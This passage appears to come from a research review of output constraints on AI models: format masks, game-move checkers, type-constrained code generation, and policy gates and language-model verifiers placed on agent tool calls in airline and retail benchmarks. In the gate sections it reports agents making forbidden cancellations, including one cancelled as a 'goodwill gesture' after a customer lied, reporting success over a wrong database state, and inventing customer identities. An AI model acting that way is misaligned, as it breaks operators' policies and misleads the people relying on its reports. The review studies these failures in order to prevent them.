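| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.4% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 0% | 15.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |

The prediction holds. The mask did not help the two models whose answers were nearly all readable, and the models that improved had all given many unreadable answers without it. The readable answers did not become more accurate. Qwen3.5-27B was right in about 84% of its readable answers with and without the mask. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B rose from 42.1% to 71.8% with format and validity masks, but it was right in about 72% of its readable answers in both cases.

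The same check can be applied in reverse to the results of Lee and colleagues. For the open models, the mask raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy under lenient scoring fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If badly formatted answers were right as often as well-formatted ones, strict scoring would have given an accuracy of about 32% without the mask and 51% with it, a gain of 19 points instead of a loss of 1.6.

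Strict scoring can also hide a loss of accuracy caused by a format mask. When asked for JSON on Last Letter, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0% without the mask and 8.4% with it, which counts as a gain. But without the mask it wrote 192 tokens on average, and Nguyen and colleagues describe a common failure in which a full prose explanation comes before the JSON. When the prompt allowed prose first, the same model scored 54.2% without a mask. A person reading its "failed" JSON responses would probably have found many right answers and concluded that the mask made performance much worse.

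So scoring explains most of the disagreement about format masks, but not all of the gains from validity masks, which Lee and colleagues didn't test separately. The two studies also chose tokens differently. Except on the AIME problems, Nguyen and colleagues had the model always take its most probable token, so a mask couldn't change an answer that already followed the format. Lee and colleagues had the model draw tokens at random, so even a model that usually follows the format could give a different answer under the mask.

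The scoring method also affects estimates of the total format tax. Lee and colleagues first graded the mathematics answers with a fixed program, which missed many correct answers inside unfamiliar markup. When they used a language model instead, the average loss on mathematics shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6.

### How a format distorts an answer

Some of the loss remains after allowing for scoring, and this remainder is format distortion. With the mask on, Llama3-8B gave perfectly readable JSON on the eight-name task but was right 1.8% of the time.

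One cause is that models reason less inside a format. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of free-text and structured answers. The structured answer was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. When a model answered correctly in free text, its structured answer was wrong about a quarter of the time. That share was lowest when the two answers had similar lengths and rose above 40% when the structured one was much shorter or much longer. The pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask. Length may not be the whole explanation, since hard questions tend to get long answers and are also easier to get wrong on a second try.

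Forcing a model to use certain words can have a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words made almost no difference. A mask that banned them and offered alternatives such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing" cut Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 94.6% to 85.8%, even though the alternatives could express the same judgement. The prompt still asked for the banned words, so the model had to work against its instructions.

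If models do worse because they reason and format at the same time, separating the two steps should help. Lee and colleagues tested this by having the model answer freely in one call and convert the answer to the required format in another. Compared with a single call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and reduced it in 2. The average improvement was 6.8 points. Qwen3-8B's loss of 5 points on science became a gain of 7, its loss of 8 on mathematics shrank to 1, and its loss of 11 on logic became a gain of 1.

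The gain of 7 is a little suspicious, because reformatting alone can't improve an answer. The extra call, which roughly doubles the number of tokens, probably also let the model finish or correct some answers, so part of the recovery may come from the additional computation.

Turning on a model's thinking mode, in which it reasons in a separate scratchpad before writing its visible answer, gave a larger average improvement of 9.2 points. It was also riskier, making 43 combinations significantly better and 11 worse, and it didn't help with writing. The scratchpad was about as long for a given question whether or not the prompt requested a format, and very little of it was about formatting. That supports the idea that a required format doesn't harm the reasoning if the model can finish it before the format applies.

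A cheaper version needs only one call. In an earlier paper, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, and only then switch on the mask. The prose-first condition in their October experiments works this way and adds fewer than 15 tokens. With format and validity masks in every case, it compares with reasoning inside JSON as follows:

| Accuracy with masks (%) | Reasoning inside JSON | Prose first, then JSON |
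|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 63.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 91.9 | 93.9 |
| Llama3-8B, Last Letter | 2.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Last Letter | 79.6 | 76.4 |

The benefit varies enormously, and Qwen3-8B actually did better inside JSON.

The worst option is a schema that leaves no room for reasoning. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found that enforcing an answer-only schema lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 15.3 points. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose by 31.6 points, which is a problem for software that treats a successful parse as a sign of a correct answer. In a smaller test, letting the model solve the problem first and applying the schema afterwards gave 40.7% accuracy with every output valid. This pattern is expected from the theoretical result on constraints that leave no room for reasoning.

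### From single questions to tool calls

An agent's tool calls differ from these test questions. A call to `get_reservation_details` contains a name and a number, so the format has little reasoning to distort, and the agent can usually think in prose before making the call. But a format that interferes with the choice of action can do more damage than one that makes a sentence worse. Lee and colleagues warned against applying their results to function calling, because constraints there often encode what is correct, not just how to present it.

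*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes an extreme case from an agent in commercial use. The agent had tools and had to return its final reply in a JSON schema. With both features on, several open-weight models stopped calling tools altogether but still produced valid JSON. The software had applied the schema's mask to everything the models wrote, so they could never write the special tags that begin a tool call, which aren't part of the schema. In the airline example, such an agent would return a well-formed reply about a reservation it had never looked up.

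The format constraint had become an unsound constraint on actions. Li and colleagues fixed this by letting the model use its tools first and applying the schema only to the final reply. The model then made tool calls again, and its replies stayed valid. They also suggest that models may prioritize schemas over actions, but the mask alone can explain the missing calls.

A constraint can also make a model less likely to take the right action even when that action is still available. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) tested three small Qwen3 models on 200 requests, each with a list of ten tools. Each request appeared once with a suitable tool in the list and once without one, when the right answer was "None". A mask restricted the model's answer to the ten tool names and "None". In English, the smallest model's accuracy at choosing a tool rose by 17 points compared with free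 generation, but its accuracy at declining fell by 29.5 points. Across the six combinations of model and language (English and Korean), accuracy at choosing a tool rose in all six and accuracy at declining fell significantly in four.

This is compatible with the P/Z result, even though "None" was always allowed, because the mask blocked longer answers that the scorer accepted, such as a sentence that declines and then explains why. A model that would normally decline in a sentence had to choose its first token from a short list of names. The measurements fit this explanation, since the mask did little harm where the model had put less than about half of its first-token probability on forbidden tokens, and the harm rose steeply above that. Picking a tool when the agent should decline is worse if the tool cancels flights than if it checks the weather.

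Janghoon Lee also tested the mask separately from the rule that usually accompanies it, which stops an answer at the end of its first line. When the smallest model was tested in Korean, the stopping rule lowered accuracy at declining by 20.0 points and the mask raised it by 19.5, so an ordinary before-and-after test would have shown almost no effect. Across the study, the mask corrected 698 failures to decline. As with the JSON questions, most of the corrections (545) were to outputs that had contained no readable answer. These were all single decisions by models with at most 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

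Another approach is to replace the format with one that suits the model better. In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), the model selects its tools in a separate step, in ordinary language. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared calls written as JSON with calls written as a short Python script, using 14 models and 309 items from a standard function-calling benchmark. Eleven of the models did as well or better with Python. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 72.2% to 82.8%, and the five Anthropic models gained between 0 and 6.5 points.

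The other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost 20 to 27 points with Python. They wrote the characters that stand for a line break instead of actual line breaks, so any script longer than one line crashed. As with GPT-5.4-nano and XML, how well a model handles a format seems to depend on details of its training, so a company would have to test its own model.

Switching from JSON to Python also changes more than the format, because a script can make many calls at once, while dependent JSON calls each take a separate turn. On 52 chained tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 80.8% with JSON and 96.2% with Python. But the functions in the Python version returned only their own arguments, so the model had to work out the intermediate results itself, which it couldn't do if they came from a real reservation database. Patel and colleagues also cite a study of coding agents, in which restricting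 the output to code changed the task completion rate by less than 3 percentage points. That study is closer to an agent's ordinary work than any of the single-question tests, and the effect was much smaller than in most of them.

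## Experiments that rule out invalid moves and code

Scoring mattered so much in the JSON experiments because a correct answer in the wrong format can still be useful to a person. An illegal chess move or a program that doesn't compile fails under any scorer, and software can usually detect either with little computation. In the formula b × (r − s), s is the share of blocked runs that would have succeeded anyway. Here it is close to zero, so almost any recovery is a gain. Games and code are therefore the clearest cases of error pruning.

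### A model that writes its own rule checker

On Kaggle's Game Arena, language models play games against each other. Illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, in a chess competition there, according to Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*. The team, from Google DeepMind, had the same model write a program to catch such moves:

1. The model writes two Python functions for a game. One proposes a legal move, and the other checks whether a given move is legal.
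2. The code plays up to 1,000 steps in ten parallel copies of the game, and stops if it makes an illegal move or crashes.
3. The model receives up to five failed steps with their error messages and rewrites the code. If the checker approved an illegal move, the model revises both functions. If the checker correctly rejected it, only the proposing function needs work.
4. A search procedure keeps many versions of the code and picks which one to improve next, until every move is legal or time runs out.
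5. In real play, the model chooses each move and the checker tests it. After a rejection, the model gets a warning and tries again.

Lou and colleagues produced checkers that block illegal moves in 145 text games, after removing any lists of available moves from the game text. Writing a checker took 14.5 rounds on average, but 64 for chess. In test runs, every move was legal in all 145 games.

They then measured playing strength in 32 of the games. In 16 two-player games, with 40 matches each, Flash with its checker won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Pro had no checker, so this doesn't show that a small model would beat a large one if both had checkers. Flash with the checker also won 64.8% of matches against Flash without one, a comparison that better isolates the checker's effect.

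In 16 one-player games, the average reward was 0.673 for unaided Flash, 0.707 for Pro and 0.745 for Flash with its checker. The results for individual games help to show where the gain came from:

| Flash, without → with checker | Legal moves | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| PegJump | 68.0% → 98.3% | 0.325 → 0.782 |
| RushHour | 82.2% → 97.2% | 0.688 → 1.000 |
| Minesweeper | 88.7% → 100% | 0.637 → 0.686 |
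| LightsOut | 100% → 99.8% | 0.730 → 0.840 |
| Secretary | 100% → 100% | 0.550 → 0.650 |
| Bandit | 99.8% → 99.8% | 0.398 → 0.208 |

PegJump and RushHour account for about two thirds of the net gain. The last three games had almost no illegal moves to remove, yet their rewards changed by 0.10 to 0.19, so a result from 20 matches of a single game is noisy. The pattern that error pruning predicts is clearer across groups of games. The average reward rose by 0.01 in the eight games where unaided Flash already made at least 99% legal moves, and by 0.13 in the other eight.

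The table also shows that a few illegal moves still got through in real play, despite the perfect score in the test runs. These games also suit the method unusually well. Lou and colleagues had Flash write a program that played the one-player games with no language model choosing the moves. The program earned 0.870, slightly more than GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort (0.844).

### How much comes from the extra attempts?

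Each rejection gives the model another attempt, and Lou and colleagues ran no control to separate the benefit of extra attempts from the benefit of the rule. They describe their method as a rejection sampler. If each attempt were an independent draw, the method would avoid the distortion that token-by-token masking caused in the 00000 example.

The extra attempts only let the model replace a move that would have been rejected anyway. It can't take back a legal move after seeing that it was bad. But a second prompt may also make the model think again about the position, and some of the gain could come from that.

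Unaided models in the chess competition already get extra attempts, which allows a partial comparison. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that models in the August 2025 event were given no list of legal moves and got three retries after an illegal move before forfeiting. *Game Arena*, the platform's technical report (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), adds that the model learns only that its move was invalid, not why. Most of Flash's losses still came from illegal moves, so a few retries were clearly not enough. The AutoHarness loop has no stated limit on attempts, and part of its advantage may come just from trying more times.

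Some evidence suggests that retries aren't necessary. *ChessArena* (2025) compared Qwen3-8B-Chess with and without a list of legal moves in its prompt. The list cut the share of illegal moves from 30.7% to 0.2% and raised the model from 28th to 5th in the ranking. The model won seven games in each condition, all by checkmate with the list and all by forfeit without it. The list gives the model information as well as narrowing its choice, so this isn't a pure test of a constraint either.

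A retry can even make the failed move more likely. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (2026) measured how a failed move's probability changes once the move and the error message are in the transcript. Across eight very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters), the probability rose by a factor of about four per token on average. Most of the increase came from the models' tendency to copy the move's text from the transcript, and the wording of the error message had little effect.

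The effect depended on how likely the models had been to play the move in the first place. They became less likely to play moves they already favored, though they still repeated 38% of them, and more likely to play moves they would never have chosen, playing 22% of those. Telling the models not to repeat the move made no difference. Describing the failure without naming the move removed most of the effect on average, while banning the exact move during generation stopped repeats but not other illegal moves. Only four of the eight models showed the effect clearly, and one showed the opposite, so a large model might not show it. Still, how often a model recovers after a block depends partly on how the harness words the rejection.

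### Legal moves and good moves

The 78% figure overstates how many losses a checker can prevent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that illegal moves cluster late in games, when the weaker models are usually already losing. Some of the forfeited games would have been lost by checkmate a few moves later.

Access to the legal moves does not make a model play well either. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues let models request the list of legal moves at any time and matched them against an opponent that moved at random. GPT-4o won 3% of its games and drew 90%. It could play for almost 200 half-moves without finishing a game. The reasoning model o3, at medium effort, won every game.

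How much a checker helps also depends on the penalty for an invalid move. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition in which, in some games, a player who makes two invalid moves in a row loses. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the software instead replaces an invalid move with "cooperate". A player has much less to gain from a checker when the software replaces mistakes with a reasonable default.

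Newer models make fewer invalid moves, so there is less to rule out. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a large improvement in chess from the Gemini 2.5 generation to Gemini 3. In the AutoHarness tests, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort made no illegal moves in 14 of the 16 one-player games. But in PegJump, 22% of its moves were illegal and it scored 0.429, well below the much weaker Flash with a checker. An otherwise strong model can have gaps like this, which are hard to predict without testing.

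### Code that has to compile

Compilers for many languages check types before a program runs. They check, for example, that a function requiring text doesn't receive a number. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) built these rules into constrained decoding for TypeScript. The software tracks the unfinished program and its variables, and accepts a token only if some continuation would satisfy the type rules. In one case, a model had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` was a number and `parseInt` requires text. Without the constraint, the model continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. The constraint made it write `.toString()` first, which converts the number to text.

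Checking grammar alone would have achieved little, because only 6% of the compile errors were errors of syntax. With the type rules, compile errors fell by 75% on one set of programming problems and 52% on the other. The number of working programs rose much less: by 3.5% when the models wrote code from scratch and 5.0% when they translated it from Python. (These are relative increases. For Qwen2.5 32B, the success rate on the first set went from 79.6% to 81.8%.)

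The two measures diverge for two reasons: most programs compiled already, and a program that compiles can still be wrong. The published counts for two models of different sizes, each writing 1,020 programs from scratch, show both effects:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that didn't compile without the constraint | 170 | 35 |
| Reduction in that number with the constraint | 99 | 26 |
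| Additional programs that worked | about 15 | 17 |
| Change in success rate | +1.4 points | +1.7 points |

The smaller model had nearly five times as many errors to prune but gained no more from pruning, because only about 15% of its rescued programs worked, compared with 65% for the larger model. In the formula, the smaller model has a larger b but a smaller r. Pruning therefore helps most when a model makes many invalid attempts but is otherwise good at the task, and those two conditions don't often occur together.

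The gains were much bigger when the task was to repair programs that had failed to compile. Working repairs rose by 37% on average, and Gemma 2 2B went from 11.6% to 20.9% on the first problem set. Every program in that task starts with a compile error, so the constraints have far more invalid code to rule out.

Extra attempts also complicate these results. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled, then used the constraint to regenerate only the failures. This is a reasonable way to imitate a complete checker, which would not interfere with a program that compiles. But some of the failures might have compiled on a second unconstrained try, which the experiment didn't include.

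The constraint increased the median generation time by 39% on one problem set and 52% on the other. It also left some programs unfinished. After a block, a model sometimes added one pointless conversion after another until it reached the time or length limit. Biagiola and colleagues saw the same behaviour when a checker blocked a valid function name, but the code blocked here was invalid, so even a sound constraint can push a model into text that it fails to complete.

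### The syntax check in SWE-agent

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), an earlier coding agent, applied a similar check to actions. It gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands designed for fixing bugs in real software. The editor discarded any edit that introduced a serious syntax error, showed the agent the error and prompted it to try again.

On 300 tasks, the agent solved 18.0% with the check, 15.0% without it, and 10.3% without the special edit command at all. The check therefore added nine solved tasks, which is a small number to base a conclusion on and fewer than the edit command added without it. The check probably helped by keeping a broken file from causing further errors, but the agent often did not recover after a failed edit. Over the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, 51.7% of runs had at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but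 only 57.2% of the time once one edit had failed.

In an example of reduced search, the same agent's search command returned at most 50 results. If there were more, it showed none and prompted the agent to be more specific. Yang and colleagues compared this with a tool that let the agent page through every match. With that tool, the agent tended to go through all the matches and use up its budget. It solved 12.0% of tasks, compared with 18.0% with the limited search and 15.7% with no search tool.

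Later designs have moved away from such interfaces. *SWE-MILE* (2026) contrasts SWE-agent with its successor mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a general command line. A restriction designed around GPT-4 Turbo's weaknesses may not suit a model without them.

### Shielding and masking in reinforcement learning

Researchers studied similar constraints before language-model agents existed, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. A shield is software that blocks any action that could lead to an unavoidable breach of a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank with a valve that must stay open for three seconds once opened. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank could overflow before the valve is allowed to close.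 A gate that checked later consequences in this way would have prevented the $400 outbound flight that left no money for the return.

Shielded programs learned faster in simulations of a robot, a car and the water tank. In an Atari submarine game, the shield made no difference to the score. In one robot task, the shielded learner found the best route only when it could submit three actions in order of preference and wasn't penalized for being corrected. Otherwise, it settled on a worse route. One plausible reason is that when the learner's only choice was unsafe, the shield replaced it with an arbitrary safe action. Even so, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones in all four settings.

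Action masking sets the probability of invalid actions to zero, as constrained decoding does for tokens. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) compared it with the usual alternative, penalising the program for invalid actions, in a simple strategy game where a worker gathers resources. On the smallest map, masking and the best penalty setting both scored 40. On all larger maps, masking still scored 40, while no penalty setting scored above 1. The largest map has 576 squares, and usually only two hold a unit the program can command, so a random choice is valid 0.3% of the time. In almost every setting with a nonzero penalty, the programs learned to stop selecting invalid units but still hardly ever earned a reward.

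*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) identifies another problem with training without a mask. As a program learns to avoid an action where it is invalid, it also becomes less likely to take that action in situations it hasn't yet encountered, even when the action is valid there.

Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask after training. The score fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest, where the program mostly tried to command units that weren't there. The mask had ruled those choices out during training, so the program had never learned to avoid them.

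## Experiments that block policy-breaking tool calls

The reservation database in τ-bench carries out cancellations even when the policy forbids them. Two teams tested checking an agent's tool calls before they run, and their results seem to conflict. Vikas Reddy and colleagues used four small programs to check calls before they reached the database, and a weak agent completed 12 percentage points more of its airline tasks. Sah and colleagues used a language model as the verifier, and their agents completed about as many tasks as without it but used two to three times as many tokens.

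### Four gates on the airline tasks

Vikas Reddy and colleagues set out to stop what they call silent policy violations, in which the agent makes a well-formed call that the policy forbids and the tool runs it without an error. The agent may then report success even though the database is wrong. When gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, attempted τ²-bench's airline tasks, 78% of its failures were wrong final states with no tool error. Retrying helps little in practice because nothing marks the runs that need it.

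The gates are short functions that read the proposed call and the database but can't change anything. One blocks cancellations that the fare, timing and insurance rules don't allow. The others block wrongly priced baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent hasn't read yet.

Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 21). A second run with new random seeds and 15 attempts per task gave almost the same gain, 12.3 points. Consistency improved even more, with the chance of solving a task on five out of five attempts rising from 8% to 26%. The new seeds make luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out overfitting, because the team chose and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks.

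If the gates caused the gain, it should appear on the tasks where they fired. On the 26 tasks where a gate fired, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a change small enough to be noise. We can apply b × (r − s) to tasks instead of runs. Here b is 52% (26 of 50 tasks) and r − s is 19.2 points, so the gates account for about 10 of the 12.4 points gained overall.

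The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how often blocked runs succeeded. A gate fired in 83 of the 250 runs, and the 26 tasks produced 43 successes, 25 more than before. If the gates made no difference to the other runs, they raised the success rate of blocked runs by about 30 percentage points, and between 30% and 52% of blocked runs succeeded. On one task, the agent kept triggering the same gate and failed all five attempts.

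#### How often the gates were right

The team checked each rejection against the benchmark's reference solution and counted it as a false block if that solution included the rejected call. They included a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, that was not among the four in the main experiment.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision | Change in success if removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
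| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

Vikas Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all the improvement, because it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. The baggage gate was almost always wrong, which a company would miss if it looked only at the overall gain.

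The last column is weak evidence for that. The passenger-count gate fired nine times, correctly each time, yet removing it appeared to raise success by 4 points. Differences of this size are probably mostly noise, and the cancellation gate's 2 points are smaller still. Better evidence comes from a task in which the customer lies about the booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agents solved it in 16 of 16 attempts with the gates, and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The gate looks up the booking time, so the customer's lie doesn't affect its decision.

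#### A stronger agent and a different domain

With GPT-5.2, the same gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. The team calls this result suggestive because they didn't replicate it and the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 points. But *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a similar gain for GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks, from 63.0% to 77.5%. That study used different rules, written in a logic language, and a different model to play the customer. The GPT-5.2 gain therefore looks more reliable than the first team thought.

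The gates did not help on retail tasks, where the tools themselves reject many forbidden calls and return an error. On eight retail tasks, success went from 62.5% to 57.8%. This difference was within the noise and came largely from a bug that blocked corrected retries. Eight tasks are too few to be conclusive, but larger tests had similar results. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports that average success went from 86.3% to 87.4% on all 114 retail tasks.

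### A language model as the verifier

Sah and colleagues compared three agent designs over 2,970 episodes of the original τ-bench, using two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the plain design, the model's tool calls run immediately. In Triad, the same model acts in turn as a planner, an actor and a verifier. Triad-Safety adds policy rules to the verifier's prompt. If the verifier rejects three proposals in one turn, the third runs anyway, but this happened in only 28 episodes.

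| Success (%) | Airline, raw | Airline, compliant | Retail, raw | Retail, compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, plain | 22.7 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Triad | 25.3 | 0.7 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Triad-Safety | 23.3 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, plain | 28.7 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, Triad | 26.0 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| GLM-4-9B, Triad-Safety | 25.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

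Raw success barely changed, but the airline figures come from three runs of 50 tasks each, so they could hide a gain or loss of several points. The two Triad designs clearly used more computation, with 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The planner accounts for some of this, and no design had a verifier without a planner, so the "verifier tax" in the paper's title overstates the overhead of verification alone. Verification by a program adds far less overhead. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the average cost of a run rose by less than 4%.

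#### Low recovery, but compared with what?

Between 6% and 26% of runs succeeded after a block, depending on the model, design and domain, but the agents also failed most of their tasks without one. In the two designs with a verifier, 21.3% of runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded, compared with 18.7% of runs with only a rejection, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. The paper also reports that GPT-OSS-20B almost never recovers from a safety rejection in retail, but this is based on only three cases.

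Allowing more turns wouldn't have helped much. In a separate retail test, doubling GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 to 30 turns raised success from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising the limit further brought no more gains. Yet the same model scored about 21% on retail in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues attribute such differences to randomness in the simulated customer, but a gap this large suggests that something else in the set-up had changed.

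#### Why almost no success counted as compliant

The compliance figures come from a strict audit of the transcripts. A run fails if the agent changes something before verifying the customer's identity, carries out an irreversible transaction without explicit confirmation, or uses even one invented detail, such as a postcode, or an identifier it hadn't retrieved from the database. According to Sah and colleagues, this last category, which includes the "John Doe" login, makes up over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail.

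The verifier could hardly have prevented these logins, because it was prompted to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. This also explains how it could catch 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals in retail while nearly every successful run still contained a violation. The two figures can't cover the same violations, because a 94% catch rate would mean about 16 blocks for every violation that got through, and these runs averaged only about 26 model calls, shared among the planner, actor and verifier.

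In every comparison in the table, compliant success (SSR) was at least as high with a verifier as without one, yet Dantas and colleagues summarise the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR". They give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one unreplicated study. They also suggest that agents invent identities because the verifier has blocked the legitimate route, but the invented name "John Doe" came from a plain agent with no verifier.

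A gate's measured benefit can depend on how strictly the policy is interpreted. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that automatically turns a written policy into a gate. On retail tasks, the gate barely changed raw success (52.4% without it, 50.2% with it). Compliant success rose from 41.0% to 47.8% when the policy was read as requiring the customer to confirm each change separately. When one "yes" could cover several announced changes, compliant success started at 47.1% and rose by less than a point. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to judge 160 calls, agreed with the paper's checking program on only half, no better than chance. Some of the disagreements were the model's factual errors, but more were differences in interpretation.

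### Why the results differ

Over two thirds of Sah and colleagues' episodes were retail tasks, where program gates didn't change raw success much either. The results differ mainly on the airline tasks, where more teams have now tested program gates, including Zhang, Kweon and Han in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026).

| Airline success (%) | Source | No gate | Gate |
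|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yu and colleagues | 22.8 | 46.8 |
| gpt-4o-mini | Vikas Reddy and colleagues | 29.6 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Zhang and colleagues | 39.0 | 54.0 |
| gemma-4-26B | Yu and colleagues | 39.2 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Vikas Reddy and colleagues | 61.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | 63.0 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Zhang and colleagues | 73.0 | 75.5 |
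| Claude Opus 4.5 | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | 78.5 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | 82.5 | 81.0 |

The simulated customers differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Some of the gains could be due to chance, but eight of the nine results are gains.

How much an agent gains from a gate seems to depend more on how often it breaks the rules than on how strong it is. Zhang and colleagues tested the same gate on two agents. Qwen3-235B tried to break a rule in 24% of its ungated runs and gained 15 points, while Qwen3.6-35B did so in 3.5% and gained almost nothing. The smaller model's remaining errors were mostly wrong flights or wrong payments, which a check against the policy rules can't detect. Weakness alone also can't explain why Sah and colleagues found no gain, because their agents started at 23%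 to 29%, about the same as Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-4o-mini, which gained a lot.

The results in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* fit the formula closely. The gate blocked at least one tool call in 33 of 150 combinations of agent and airline task (22%), and the success rate in those combinations rose by 31.1 percentage points. Multiplying 22% by 31.1 gives 6.8 points, which is the whole average gain.

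Stronger models may still recover better from blocked calls. For gpt-4o-mini, the run-level estimate was a gain of 30 percentage points in blocked runs. For GPT-5.2, the gates fired in 43 runs and the affected tasks produced 30 more successes, so the same calculation gives a gain of about 70 points. This is only rough evidence because there were so few runs.

Yu and colleagues compared their gate, which is a program, with a language-model verifier in the same harness. The verifier reached 47.2% on the airline tasks and the program 47.6%, so a language model can evidently do the job. An average run took 37 seconds with the verifier and 21 with the program. But when they ran the verifier on a local model, the chance of solving a task on all five attempts was 16%, against 32% with the program and 20% with no check. Sah and colleagues had models of 9 and 20 billion parameters check their own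 work, so a poor verifier may explain part of their result.

Sah and colleagues say their verifiers sometimes rejected harmless identity checks, but they don't count how often this happened. A moderate number of false blocks needn't cancel the benefit. The audit of Vikas Reddy and colleagues' gates found that 60 of the 302 rejections by the four main ones were wrong, and success still rose.

Some false blocks are especially damaging because they stop the agent in every conversation. Yu and colleagues found that one automatically written rule, which required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, also blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never proceed. Their compiler checks for such errors before the rules take effect. Without those checks, 8 of 14 airline rules in one test could not have worked.

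Subtler errors got through. One of the gate's rules stops basic economy passengers from upgrading their cabin, even though the policy allows it. The researchers' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so all 228 of the gate's airline refusals looked correct when they compared the two sets.

**The error message.** Both original studies gave the agent a reason for each rejection, and neither tested a refusal without one. Part of the benefit could therefore come from the information. Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by using the same rules in three ways with Qwen3-235B:

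| Qwen3-235B, 100 runs each | Success (%) | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 39 | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules shown after lookups | 52 | 4 |
| Warning, but an identical second call runs | 49 | 8 |
| Gate | 54 | 0 |

Most of the gain in raw success didn't require enforcement. The three forms of help didn't differ reliably on that measure, but only the gate stopped every forbidden change. In one run with warnings, the simulated customer said that a colleague had promised a refund. The agent acknowledged that the reservation didn't qualify but cancelled it anyway as a "goodwill gesture".

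**Benchmark version.** Vikas Reddy and colleagues used the corrected τ²-bench tasks, while Sah and colleagues used the originals. In an older version, the reference solution to one task cancels a reservation that the policy doesn't allow to be cancelled, so a correct gate makes that task impossible to pass, but one task is worth only 2 points. The bigger problem is that the original airline scores are hard to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 30% for GPT-5 and 16% for GPT-4.1, while an agent that quits immediately scores 38%. All six airline scores in Sah and colleagues' table are also below 38%.

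The most convincing explanation is that the two checkers blocked different things. A run with an ineligible cancellation would have failed anyway, so any recovery after a block raises the raw success rate, whereas a run that skips an identity check might well have passed, so blocking it can do little to raise that rate. The verifier prompt that Sah and colleagues published deals mainly with identity checks. They also describe one rejected cancellation, after which the agent refused the refund and passed the task, but they don't say how common such cases were.

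### Does the grading give the gate part of the answer?

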